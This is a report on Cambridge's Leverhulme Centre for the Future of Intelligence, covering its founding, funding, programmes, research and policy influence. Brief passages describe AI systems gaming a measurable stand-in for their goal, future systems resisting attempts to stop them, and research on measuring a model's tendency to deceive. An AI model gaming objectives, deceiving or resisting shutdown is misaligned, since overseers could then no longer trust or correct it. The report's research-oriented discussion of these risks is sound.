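# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: track record, influence and criticism

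## What the centre is and what it set out to do

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people and societies, now and over the coming decades. Its researchers come from machine learning, philosophy, history, literary studies, engineering, design and other fields, according to the university's page for prospective donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Cambridge announced the centre in December 2015 and opened it in October 2016. The philosopher Huw Price led it as academic director. Stephen Cave, the executive director, had a doctorate in philosophy and had worked as a diplomat in the British Foreign Office, according to XPRIZE's short biography, *Stephen Cave*. The centre's core funding was £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme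 Trust, a British charity that pays for academic research, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an account Price wrote for European philosophers of science.

CFI was one of four winners of the Trust's funding competition, according to *Pioneering intelligent futures*, a notice from Trinity College, the Cambridge college where Price was a fellow. The university's humanities research centre, CRASSH, developed the bid with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Price had co-founded CSER with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, according to CFI's *Huw Price*, so the two centres shared a founder. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) nonetheless described CFI as a stand-alone centre with which CSER would collaborate extensively.

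The centre's hub was at Cambridge, and it had what it calls spokes at three other universities. Nick Bostrom led the one at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell the one at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom already ran the Future of Humanity Institute. In *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), the Oxford Martin School called it the largest research institute in the world working on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Bostrom expected the Leverhulme money to help expand the institute's research.

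### Three neighbouring fields

AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, mostly in systems already in use. Its standard topics are bias, opacity and the power that AI gives to whoever controls it. A researcher might ask whether a program that ranks job applicants treats women worse than men, or whether a rejected applicant can find out why the program ranked her low.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. The worry about AI is mainly that future systems far more capable than people might pursue goals that people do not share and resist attempts to stop them. Much of the research on this risk is forecasting, strategy and policy work that requires no engineering.

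Technical alignment is the engineering problem of building and training AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Developers usually train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to satisfy the stand-in without doing what they intended. An early CFI project on alignment aimed to find ways of preventing AI systems from "inadvertently acting in ways inimical to human values", according to the centre's *Completed Projects*.

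People in the field often call the first of these concerns "near-term" and the other two "long-term". The labels are rough, since present systems already have alignment failures, but they appear in almost everything written about the centre, including its founders' account of its purpose.

### What the founders promised

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director and had helped develop the bid, gave the fullest statement of the centre's purpose in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015). He wrote that CFI would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", and that its remit would be broader than that of CSER, whose AI work concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of a nearer-term problem for the new centre.

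He also promised about ten new postdoctoral posts at the partner universities and elsewhere, with research probably starting in April 2017. He said ten years of secure funding would help turn a young field into one where talented people could expect lasting careers, which he counted among the most important things the centre would achieve. The founders would also try to secure longer-lasting funding beyond the grant.

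Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote this for the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. He was clearly addressing people who already cared about AI risk, since he went on to tell them which other safety groups were hiring. The formal press release below his introduction does not include the phrase about safety "at its core". It opens with human-level machine intelligence and quotes Russell and Stephen Hawking on how momentous that would be, but it describes the centre's task as exploring the opportunities and challenges of AI, "both short and long term". The founders' own statements therefore gave readers reason to expect either a safety centre with some wider interests, as in the introduction, or a general centre on AI and society, as in the release.

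Price later gave another description of the mission, which was to build a new interdisciplinary community, with strong links to technologists and policymakers, that would help people make the best of AI. By then CFI had ten projects, most with at least one postdoctoral researcher, which suggests that it had about the ten posts it had promised within its first few years. The other promises are harder to check, because it takes longer than the length of a grant to see whether a career lasts, and "at its core" is a matter of judgement.

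The early projects show that alignment was part of the plan in practice. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed the value alignment problem, autonomous weapons, responsible innovation and the nature of intelligence among the projects on the centre's website at its opening. Price also named aligning AI with human values as a project with a strong technical focus, along with making machine learning fair and interpretable. The alignment and weapons projects are now in the centre's archive of finished work. CFI may not have dropped the subjects, since academic projects end when their money or staff run out, and Cambridge still lists automated warfare among the centre's topics.

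### The centre now

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had replaced this loose set of projects with five research programmes by September 2025:

- Kinds of Intelligence studies machines, humans and other animals together, to learn what intelligence is.
- AI: Futures and Responsibility asks how the long-term development of AI can be safe and beneficial.
- AI: Narratives and Justice looks at the cultures that shape how people imagine and build AI, and at what follows for diversity and social justice.
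- AI: Trust and Society examines the effects of present systems on fairness, accountability and democracy.
- AI: Innovation and Praxis develops tools and methods for designing beneficial AI, and also studies AI in creative work.

Long-term safety, the "core" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, is the stated aim of one programme in five. This count is a crude measure because it leaves out each programme's staff and funding, and CFI does not appear to publish a breakdown. Still, the count fits the formal press release better than it fits his introduction.

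In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brought CFI and CSER together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, and Cave became its first director. The University of Cambridge's launch article, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, describes the Centre for Human-Inspired AI as responsible for technical development, while the other two centres work on how technology affects society. That division would give CFI hardly any role in technical alignment, but it is looser in practice. CFI's Kinds of Intelligence team builds tests of what AI systems can do, and was hiring programmers for this work around the end of 2024.

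The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* assigns extinction and civilisational collapse to CSER, and the task of making AI "broadly beneficial" to CFI. CFI's long list of topics includes algorithmic transparency, consciousness, discrimination, geopolitics and the natural environment. Existential risk is not on the list, although CFI's joint programme with CSER deals with it.

Oxford has dropped out of most descriptions of the partnership. The staff page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists two spokes, Berkeley and Imperial, and the University of Cambridge (2024) named the same two when it advertised for an administrator that August. Other pages still include Oxford, among them Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*, a national directory entry last changed in July 2026. The most likely explanation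 is that nobody has updated the old text. The University of Cambridge's *Research Software Engineer (Open Philanthropy)*, a job description from the winter of 2024–25, names two partners in one passage and three in another. Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024, so it would not be surprising if the link had lapsed, but neither university seems to have announced that the partnership ended or explained why it might have.

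Price stepped down as academic director in October 2021 and stayed on as chair of the centre's strategy group. Cave is now academic director of CFI and co-director of the wider Institute for Technology and Humanity. By March 2026 the institute had announced a new executive director, Dr Rachel Adams. She is the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable approaches to governing AI, so her background is closer to the justice side of CFI's work than to the study of existential risk.

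Adams may hold the post only briefly. Cambridge had advertised a job with the same title in *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*. That job was for three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026, as cover while Cave helps to run the institute. The institute gave no term or hours when it announced Adams's appointment, so it is unclear whether she took the job on those conditions.

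### Money after the grant

Neither Cambridge nor the Leverhulme Trust appears to have published when the grant ends. Ten years from the centre's opening would be October 2026, while ten years from April 2017, when Ó hÉigeartaigh expected research posts to begin, would be spring 2027. In 2024 the university advertised for an administrator to run the centre day to day, with funds for the post until 31 March 2027 "in the first instance". This suggests the later date, but the university could be paying its administrators from another source.

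No successor grant of similar size is public either. The Trust does plan to spend £50 million on new centres, with up to £10 million for each over a decade, according to *Research funding requires research capacity*, an article on the British higher-education site Wonkhe. The article lists "ethical AI" among the subjects of previous Leverhulme centres, presumably meaning CFI, but nothing suggests that CFI will get any of the new money.

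The centre's visible funding comes from several sources. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker and a large funder of AI safety work, paid for a project on testing AI agents, including a programmer for one day a week until September 2026. The consultancy Accenture and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, paid for studies that compare AI abilities with the demands of human jobs. DARPA, the American military research agency, funded an earlier project on evaluating AI systems. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, supports a joint programme with the University of Bonn on social justice and sustainability in technology, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025). Cambridge is also asking philanthropists and companies to fund the centre, and it made fundraising one of the executive director's duties.

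Teaching is the steadier source of jobs. CFI runs a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society, mostly for working professionals, and a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The University of Cambridge offered a permanent post in *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*, a job description with a closing date of February 2025, and gave student demand as the reason for the opening. It was also recruiting an assistant professor in AI and ethical design. These posts are the nearest CFI has yet come to the lasting careers in the 2015 plan, but they come from ethics courses, while Ó hÉigeartaigh had been writing about careers in a field he described to his readers as AI safety. CFI's core grant lets it choose its own research questions. Once the grant runs out, its research will depend more on what outside funders want studied and what students want to learn.

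### Who gets the credit

AI: Futures and Responsibility is the programme closest to the 2015 "core" and the one that CFI does not run alone. Its website describes it as a collaboration between CFI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and many of its people have had titles at both. The table compares the staff on CFI's page for the programme with the list on CSER's website in early 2025.

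| Researcher | Title at CFI | Title at CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Associate Director (Research Strategy), Programme Director | Former Executive Director, Programme Director of the joint programme |
| Haydn Belfield | Research Fellow | Academic Project Manager |
| John Burden | Senior Research Fellow, Programme Co-Director | Former Senior Research Associate |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Senior Research Fellow | Research Affiliate |
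| Jess Whittlestone | Senior Research Fellow, 2018–2021 | Former Senior Research Associate |
| Matthijs Maas | Associate Fellow | Research Affiliate, former Research Associate |

Outsiders understandably confuse the two centres. In April 2025 the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI billed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as director of CSER (SCAI, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, 2025), a job that Matthew Connelly held at about that time. His University of Cambridge staff profile, *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, gives his department as CFI. Advice he gives to a government could therefore be recorded under either centre's name.

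Papers raise the same difficulty. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Asaf Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the ethics of rushing AI into use in a crisis. The joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, lists the article as its own work in *Research themes*. All four researchers appear on CSER's list, and two of them appear on CFI's page for the programme. Either centre can legitimately claim the article, so anyone who adds up the two centres' achievements will count it twice.

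This affects CFI's other programmes less, though they are not wholly separate, because its project on the global politics of AI belongs to both the joint programme and Narratives and Justice. For work from the joint programme, the safest course is to credit the programme by name and treat CFI's share as unknown.

Even a clean division of credit would not show what would have happened without the centre. CSER existed before CFI and was already working on AI. If the Trust had turned the bid down, Ó hÉigeartaigh and some of his colleagues might have done much the same research under CSER's name, with less money and fewer people. The centre's effect is even less certain at the spokes. Bostrom had been running his institute for a decade before the grant, and Russell was a leading AI researcher before he had any connection with CFI, so their later influence is weak evidence of the grant's effect.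 It is easier to argue that CFI made a distinct contribution through its programmes on narratives, justice and the comparison of minds, which did not obviously fit within CSER.

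## Research output and citations

Only one public count seems to compare CFI's research with that of similar organisations, and it stops at 2020. Two people compiled it as a side project to help donors choose among groups working on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. In December 2020, a reviewer used their figures to rank CFI third by citations to meta-safety research, which covers strategy, forecasting and governance but not technical methods. The Future of Humanity Institute came first and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute second. The reviewer also ranked CSER third, so either the two Cambridge centres tied or one of them was fourth.

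The compilers included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had prompted it and it probably wouldn't have been written otherwise. Their quality standards were looser, and a preprint could qualify without peer review. For the ranking, they used about 360 papers, books and reports, including technical work, from 17 organisations with at least some declared interest in safety. They took the citation counts from Google Scholar.

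When a paper belonged to several organisations, the compilers divided its citations equally. If one CFI researcher and one CSER researcher wrote a paper with 100 citations, each centre received 50. This avoided counting joint work twice, but the split was arbitrary because it ignored who had done the work. An organisation also received a share if the paper acknowledged its funding, so CFI could have gained credit for work at Oxford that acknowledged the Leverhulme grant.

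Third place out of 17 is respectable, but some of the 17, such as Google DeepMind, worked mainly on technical safety and were not close competitors. The rule about motive also excluded much of CFI's work, such as research on biased algorithms, which people would do whether or not they worried about transformative AI. The compilers warned that citations measure, at best, how much other researchers discuss a paper. Authors cite work they think is wrong, and a paper may change a minister's mind without being cited for it.

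The field has also grown considerably since the count was made. An automated survey of leading machine-learning conferences found 26 safety papers in 2020 and 370 in 2024. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 30,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022, using a much wider definition of safety that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Nobody seems to have published a newer ranking that includes CFI, and its place in one would depend heavily on the definition of safety used.

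### The AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) is the kind of meta-safety research the compilers were looking for. Both worked at CFI, Ó hÉigeartaigh as a project leader, according to *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, the University of Cambridge's submission on the centre's effects to the UK's 2021 research assessment. The paper won the best paper award at that year's main conference on AI, ethics and society. The university also credits it with some influence on OpenAI's Charter.

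Politicians and executives had begun to describe AI as a race whose winner would gain a lasting advantage. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this talk is dangerous even if no race is under way. Someone who believes in the race will see time spent on testing or negotiating rules as ground lost to a rival. The rival hears the same talk and speeds up too, which starts a real race. That race would make conflict more likely, and winning it would also be dangerous because the winner would hold great power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

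Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued from incentives and did not measure how much difference the rhetoric makes. A critic could object that companies would compete for profit and armies for security whatever anyone called it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that some of the rhetoric reflected real competition for researchers and national ambitions. Their argument requires only that the rhetoric makes the competition worse, which is plausible but hard to test.

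Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of a race between America and China for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article draws heavily on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with him, so it presents their joint argument rather than an outside assessment.

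Part of that case is that the Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Beijing also has not tried to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. The rest concerns who in America gains from the story. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan.

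Transformer also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and that China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI. Calling the race a "fiction" therefore fits the Chinese state's policy better than it fits some Chinese companies. It is also in tension with the 2018 paper, because if talk of a race tends to produce one, the race will become more real as Washington keeps repeating the story.

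### Principles and pictures

By 2019 companies, governments and professional bodies had published many lists of principles for AI, most of which said that AI should benefit people, respect their privacy and treat them fairly. Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Cave, all then at CFI, argued in *The role and limits of principles in AI ethics* (2019) that these lists give little help in practice because the principles conflict.

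Suppose a hospital wants to train a program to spot kidney failure early. The program will work best if it learns from every patient's records, but respect for privacy and autonomy favours asking each patient first. If patients from one minority refuse more often than others, the program will learn less about them and miss more of their cases, so the hospital will have treated people less equally by respecting their choices. The list includes all three principles but does not rank them.

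Whittlestone and her colleagues wanted people to state such conflicts openly and develop ways of dealing with them. The hospital would first ask whether the conflict is real. If it could protect the records well enough that few patients would refuse, the problem would mostly be money and engineering. If the conflict remains, somebody has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable and whether the patients most affected get a say.

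The paper's main weakness is that it does not say how to make that decision. A company could even cite trade-offs to excuse giving up some of its customers' privacy. But the paper's account of the problem still holds, and it applies to any new list of principles. The four researchers and their CFI colleague Kanta Dihal extended the work that year in a research roadmap for the Nuffield Foundation.

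Cave and Dihal's "The Whiteness of AI" (2020) is further from the safety field, and would probably have failed the database's test of motive. They observed that people mostly picture intelligent machines as white, in colour or in apparent ethnicity, and gave examples from humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock photographs and film. They considered three explanations. The first is that the people who make these images are mostly white. The second is that Western culture associates intelligence, professional standing and power with white people, so machines with those qualities are portrayed as white. The third is that white machines let white audiences imagine a comfortable future in which all the work is done for them and people of colour do not appear. They thought such images could worsen existing prejudice and distract people from the harm AI does to other groups.

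One sceptic replied that black robots would have been just as easy to condemn, since the word "robot" comes from a Slavic term for forced labour. This is a fair challenge to any theory under which either colour would be objectionable. Cave and Dihal's third explanation partly answers it, because it concerns who is missing from the picture as well as the colour of the servants. Their evidence is a more serious problem, because a collection of examples can establish that a pattern exists but cannot show how the pictures affect viewers.

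### Testing machines like animals

In April 2019, a CFI team led by Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, opened the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programmers entered AI agents that had to find food in a simulated arena. The organisers adapted the tasks from experiments on animals. In one classic experiment of this kind, the animal must understand that food still exists after it disappears behind a barrier. The organisers published the arena and a list of the abilities they would test, but kept some of the tests secret so that an agent could not succeed just by practising them.

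Two companies gave the University of Cambridge statements about the arena's value. Olga Afanasjeva, chief operating officer of the AI company GoodAI, said that GoodAI had lacked a full curriculum for AI based on methods of measuring animal intelligence, and that the arena was "now added to our research roadmap". A machine-learning engineer at Samsung Electronics said that without the competition his team would have found it difficult to evaluate its motion-planning algorithms objectively. Neither was neutral, since GoodAI had worked with CFI on the competition and adopted it as its own challenge for 2019, and the engineer had taken part. Their statements are good evidence that both companies found the arena useful at the time, but they do little to show that it changed how the industry tests AI.

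Researchers still refer to the competition. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, mentions it as one of the tests that AI researchers might borrow from the study of animals. The paper also cautions that, in all such tests, success at a task does not establish the ability behind it. An agent might reach hidden food through a habit that happens to work in that arena. CFI computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had argued in 2017 that specialised systems can be judged by how well they do their tasks, but that more general ones need tests of ability.

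### General scales for AI

Hernández-Orallo and a large group of colleagues have since built such tests for language models, which is the closest CFI has come to technical safety research. They started from a familiar complaint about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but nobody can tell from that score whether R1 will get the next question right or how it will do on a different mathematics test.

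Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated every question for what it demands, instead of using a single score, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A nineteenth measure records how hard it is to guess the answer. A classic puzzle about what a girl believes after someone moves her marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

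The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people scored a sample and agreed on a common answer. The average rank correlation between the model's ratings and the agreed ones was 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the questions in the same order.

The next step was to measure the models. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted how often a model succeeded at each level of demand, using only questions that demanded no more on any other scale. They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

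P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average score on the questions behind that figure was 62%. If a tester repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times over, the average would fall below 40%, while the ability would stay at 4.3.

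A tester can compare a model's abilities directly with a question's demands. If the model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks do not test what their makers intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also depended heavily on several other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one.

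Zhou and colleagues also tested 15 models. Larger models did better on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and at picking out relevant information. The reasoning models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

The harder test was predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to do this from the question's 19 ratings. They compared it with one that used a standard numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model that they had trained on the full text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. Discrimination is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.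 Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

| Predictor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Llama trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

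The ratings barely beat the trained Llama at telling success from failure, as one of the co-authors concedes in an essay, *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*. Their advantage is better calibration, which matters if someone wants to use a model only where it is, say, 95% likely to succeed. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, the simple predictor also took only four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the Llama.

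The results were weaker when Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks. Discrimination fell to 0.75, and the reasoning models, which included the most capable in the study, lost the most. The researchers think they had too few very hard questions, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. Even if they are right, the method was least reliable on strong models facing unfamiliar problems, where safety researchers would most want to use it. Developers have since released models more capable than all 15 in the study, so the scales need harder questions to stay useful.

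*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes the levels as based on a rough rule of thumb about how many people could answer a question, and ties them to an estimate for the world's population. On a scale with base 10, a question that one person in a thousand could answer would be at level 3.

All of this measures what a model can do but does not show what it will try to do, which is the central worry in alignment. The co-author's essay proposes adding scales for "propensities", such as a tendency to deceive when the stakes are high, and using them to predict which situations are unsafe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure propensities, using the same ratings. The co-author's essay also acknowledges a drawback, which is that a test that reveals a model's weakest abilities tells developers what to improve.

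Other researchers are using the scales for more ordinary purposes. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper. *Nature* published the main study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, on 1 April 2026.

Sources differ on how much of this work to credit to CFI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the University of Cambridge led the study and lists CFI among several Cambridge departments. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the set of rated questions, credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València, and leaves Cambridge out of its credit line. CFI's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website, says that researchers at CFI, Microsoft and Princeton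 started the work together.

The author list on the 2025 preprint is a better guide than any of these. Seven of the 25 authors gave CFI as an affiliation, including the first two listed and the corresponding author, Hernández-Orallo, who gave a Valencia address. CFI was clearly one of the main contributors, but the study would have been much harder without its partners.

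## Influence on governments, institutions and companies

The fullest account of CFI's effects outside universities is the "impact case study" that Cambridge submitted to the UK's 2021 research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The public funders who run the REF ask each university for case studies on what its research has changed in the wider world. Cambridge's study of CFI covers the years up to 2020.

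### How to read an impact case study

The university fills in a standard form, with about 100 words for a summary, 500 for the research and 750 for its effects, and may list up to ten supporting sources. Expert panels then judge the effects by "reach", meaning how many people or groups benefited and how varied they were, and "significance", meaning how much difference the research made. REF 2021 explains in its guidance for people writing testimonials that the results help decide how much public money each university receives. Impact counted for 25% of the overall result, according to *REF2021 the countdown*, a set of slides by David Price, who chaired one of the main panels.

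Cambridge therefore had good reason to claim as much impact as it could defend, and little reason to describe what other people had contributed. The rules set some limits. Auditors could ask for the evidence behind a claim, and a university could name up to five people per study for them to contact, according to *Latest REF2021 intelligence* (2019) by Fast Track Impact, a firm that trains researchers. But the panels accepted that the link between research and impact can be "indirect and non-linear", as Bournemouth University's *REF frequently asked questions impact* (2019) put it. A university had to show that its research contributed to a change, but not that the change would have failed without it.

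Testimonials are good evidence that CFI's help was real and welcome, but weak evidence of how much it mattered compared with help from others. The REF 2021 guidance advised witnesses to discuss the researchers' contribution with them before writing a statement, and then to send them the statement. Witnesses therefore heard the university's version first. The university also chose whom to ask, so an official who had found CFI's advice useless would not appear in the file. On the other hand, the guidance asked for facts rather than opinions, and asked witnesses to say whether the research was the main evidence or one source among many. A named civil servant also has a reputation to protect.

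### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The University of Cambridge described CFI's influence on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) as CFI's biggest impact on British policy in this period. The CDEI advised the UK government on data and AI. Cambridge traced CFI's role in the CDEI to Huw Price.

In April 2016, six months before CFI opened, Price sent evidence in a personal capacity to a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI. His submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, called for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. He wanted it to focus explicitly on the long term from the start, because he feared that short-term concerns would otherwise always push the larger questions aside.

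That October, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* recommended a standing Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments", a much broader remit than Price had wanted.

Cambridge wrote that the committee "agreed with Price's suggestion", citing paragraph 65 of the report. Neither that paragraph nor the rest of the passage on governance names Price. The passage credits the idea of a commission to joint evidence from CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two other organisations, which wanted something like the 1980s Warnock inquiry into the ethics of IVF. It also mentions a proposal from Nesta, an innovation charity, for a "Machine Intelligence Commission". Price was a founder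 of CSER and may have contributed to the joint evidence, but the achievement would then be CSER's at least as much as CFI's. The Oxford Martin School also announced that its researchers had contributed to the committee's inquiry.

In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, called for an independent body to oversee how organisations use data. Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, praised the proposal in a speech at CFI's first annual conference and said it resembled one in his party's manifesto, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In September CFI researchers told a House of Lords committee that such a body should also cover AI. The government announced the CDEI in the November Budget, with a remit covering both data and AI.

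Several organisations then took some of the credit. The British Academy (2017) pointed to its report with the Royal Society. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) said that the academies' recommendation had "in part led" to the decision, and the Royal Society's *Prime Minister speech on national centre for ethical oversight of AI* (2018) said that the plans reflected the academies' calls. These organisations had made or backed the proposal, so they were no more neutral than Cambridge. But Hancock's speech supports their version, even though his audience would have liked to hear about CFI.

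CFI's main evidence of influence comes from DCMS, the government department for digital policy. Cora Govett, a deputy director there, wrote that Cave gave her team "critical help" in establishing the need for a new body, CDEI, and "heavily shaped" its "early programme of work". She said he and his colleagues had joined several roundtables and contributed to a discussion paper on "targeting", the use of data about people to decide what they see online.

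Her account fits what the CDEI later did. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) reported that the body's first two studies would be on how data shapes people's online experiences and on bias in algorithmic decisions. Both topics are close to CFI's interests, but neither was an unusual choice. Respondents to the government's consultation had raised data-driven political campaigning and biased recruitment software as urgent problems, and CFI was only one of dozens of organisations the government listed as having replied.

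Cambridge conceded in the case study that CFI was "one of many organisations lobbying" for the new body. Britain would probably have set up something like the CDEI without CFI, given the academies' report, the manifesto and the Commons committee. Cave's advice more plausibly affected which subjects the body took up first. The academies had asked for a body to oversee data, so CFI may also have strengthened the case for including AI, although MPs and Nesta had already asked for a body on AI.

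Even if Price's evidence did start the process, the body that emerged did not meet his main condition. Ottoline Leyser, who co-chaired the academies' project, expected the CDEI to handle "more near term issues and needs". She thought a separate organisation, which the Nuffield Foundation was planning, could consider longer-term issues (Leyser, 2017, *Letter from Ottoline Leyser to Lord Patel*). The CDEI's terms of reference did include looking out for new technologies, but they also included balancing ethics with innovation and considering Britain's attractiveness to investors.

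In 2018 ministers promised to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, which would have made it harder for a later government to dissolve, but they do not seem to have done so. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024) reported. By then it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

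In January 2025 the department split the unit's staff among three of its teams. People working on algorithmic transparency and on responsible use of AI in public services went to the Government Digital Service, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Those working on AI assurance (checking that AI products do what their makers promise) joined a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team that studied public attitudes moved to digital inclusion. A minister confirmed the split that October in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

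In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and share out its work, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The Government Digital Service is moving to DCMS, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, so some of the CDEI's old work will return to the department that created it. The CDEI, which Cave helped to set up, lasted a little over six years, though its effects may survive in the habits of the teams that inherited its work.

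### The other claims, from strongest to weakest

Cambridge has better evidence that CFI influenced the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the ethics of data and AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, created the institute after a consultation in 2017 and 2018, with £5 million for its first five years. Tim Gardam, the foundation's chief executive, wrote that contributions from CFI's director at a Royal Society seminar initially shaped his approach to the institute's remit. Nuffield then paid CFI for the research roadmap by Whittlestone and her colleagues to inform the institute's thinking in its first months. According to Gardam, the institute's mission statement and strategy reflect CFI's conclusions.

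Here a client commissioned work for a specific purpose and then said it had used the work, which is much easier to believe than a general statement about helpful conversations. However, Gardam had an interest in showing that his foundation had spent its money well. CFI was not among the seven partners that Nuffield named in November 2017, when it announced what was evidently the plan for this institute. CFI seems to have helped set the agenda of an institution that others had already decided to build.

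In November 2019 CFI and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a joint centre on AI ethics and governance. Cambridge says the joint centre's success led Nuffield to put resources into similar partnerships, a smaller claim that Gardam's testimonial also supports.

CFI worked with Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office, on a series of events that included a 2018 workshop on risk and AI. Cambridge cites a statement from that office as confirmation that the workshop helped officials navigate a new system for governing AI. Cambridge also says the workshop "played a role" in Singapore's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, a guide for companies, but gives no separate source for this. Without the text of the statement, readers can be fairly confident about the workshop but not about its role in the framework.

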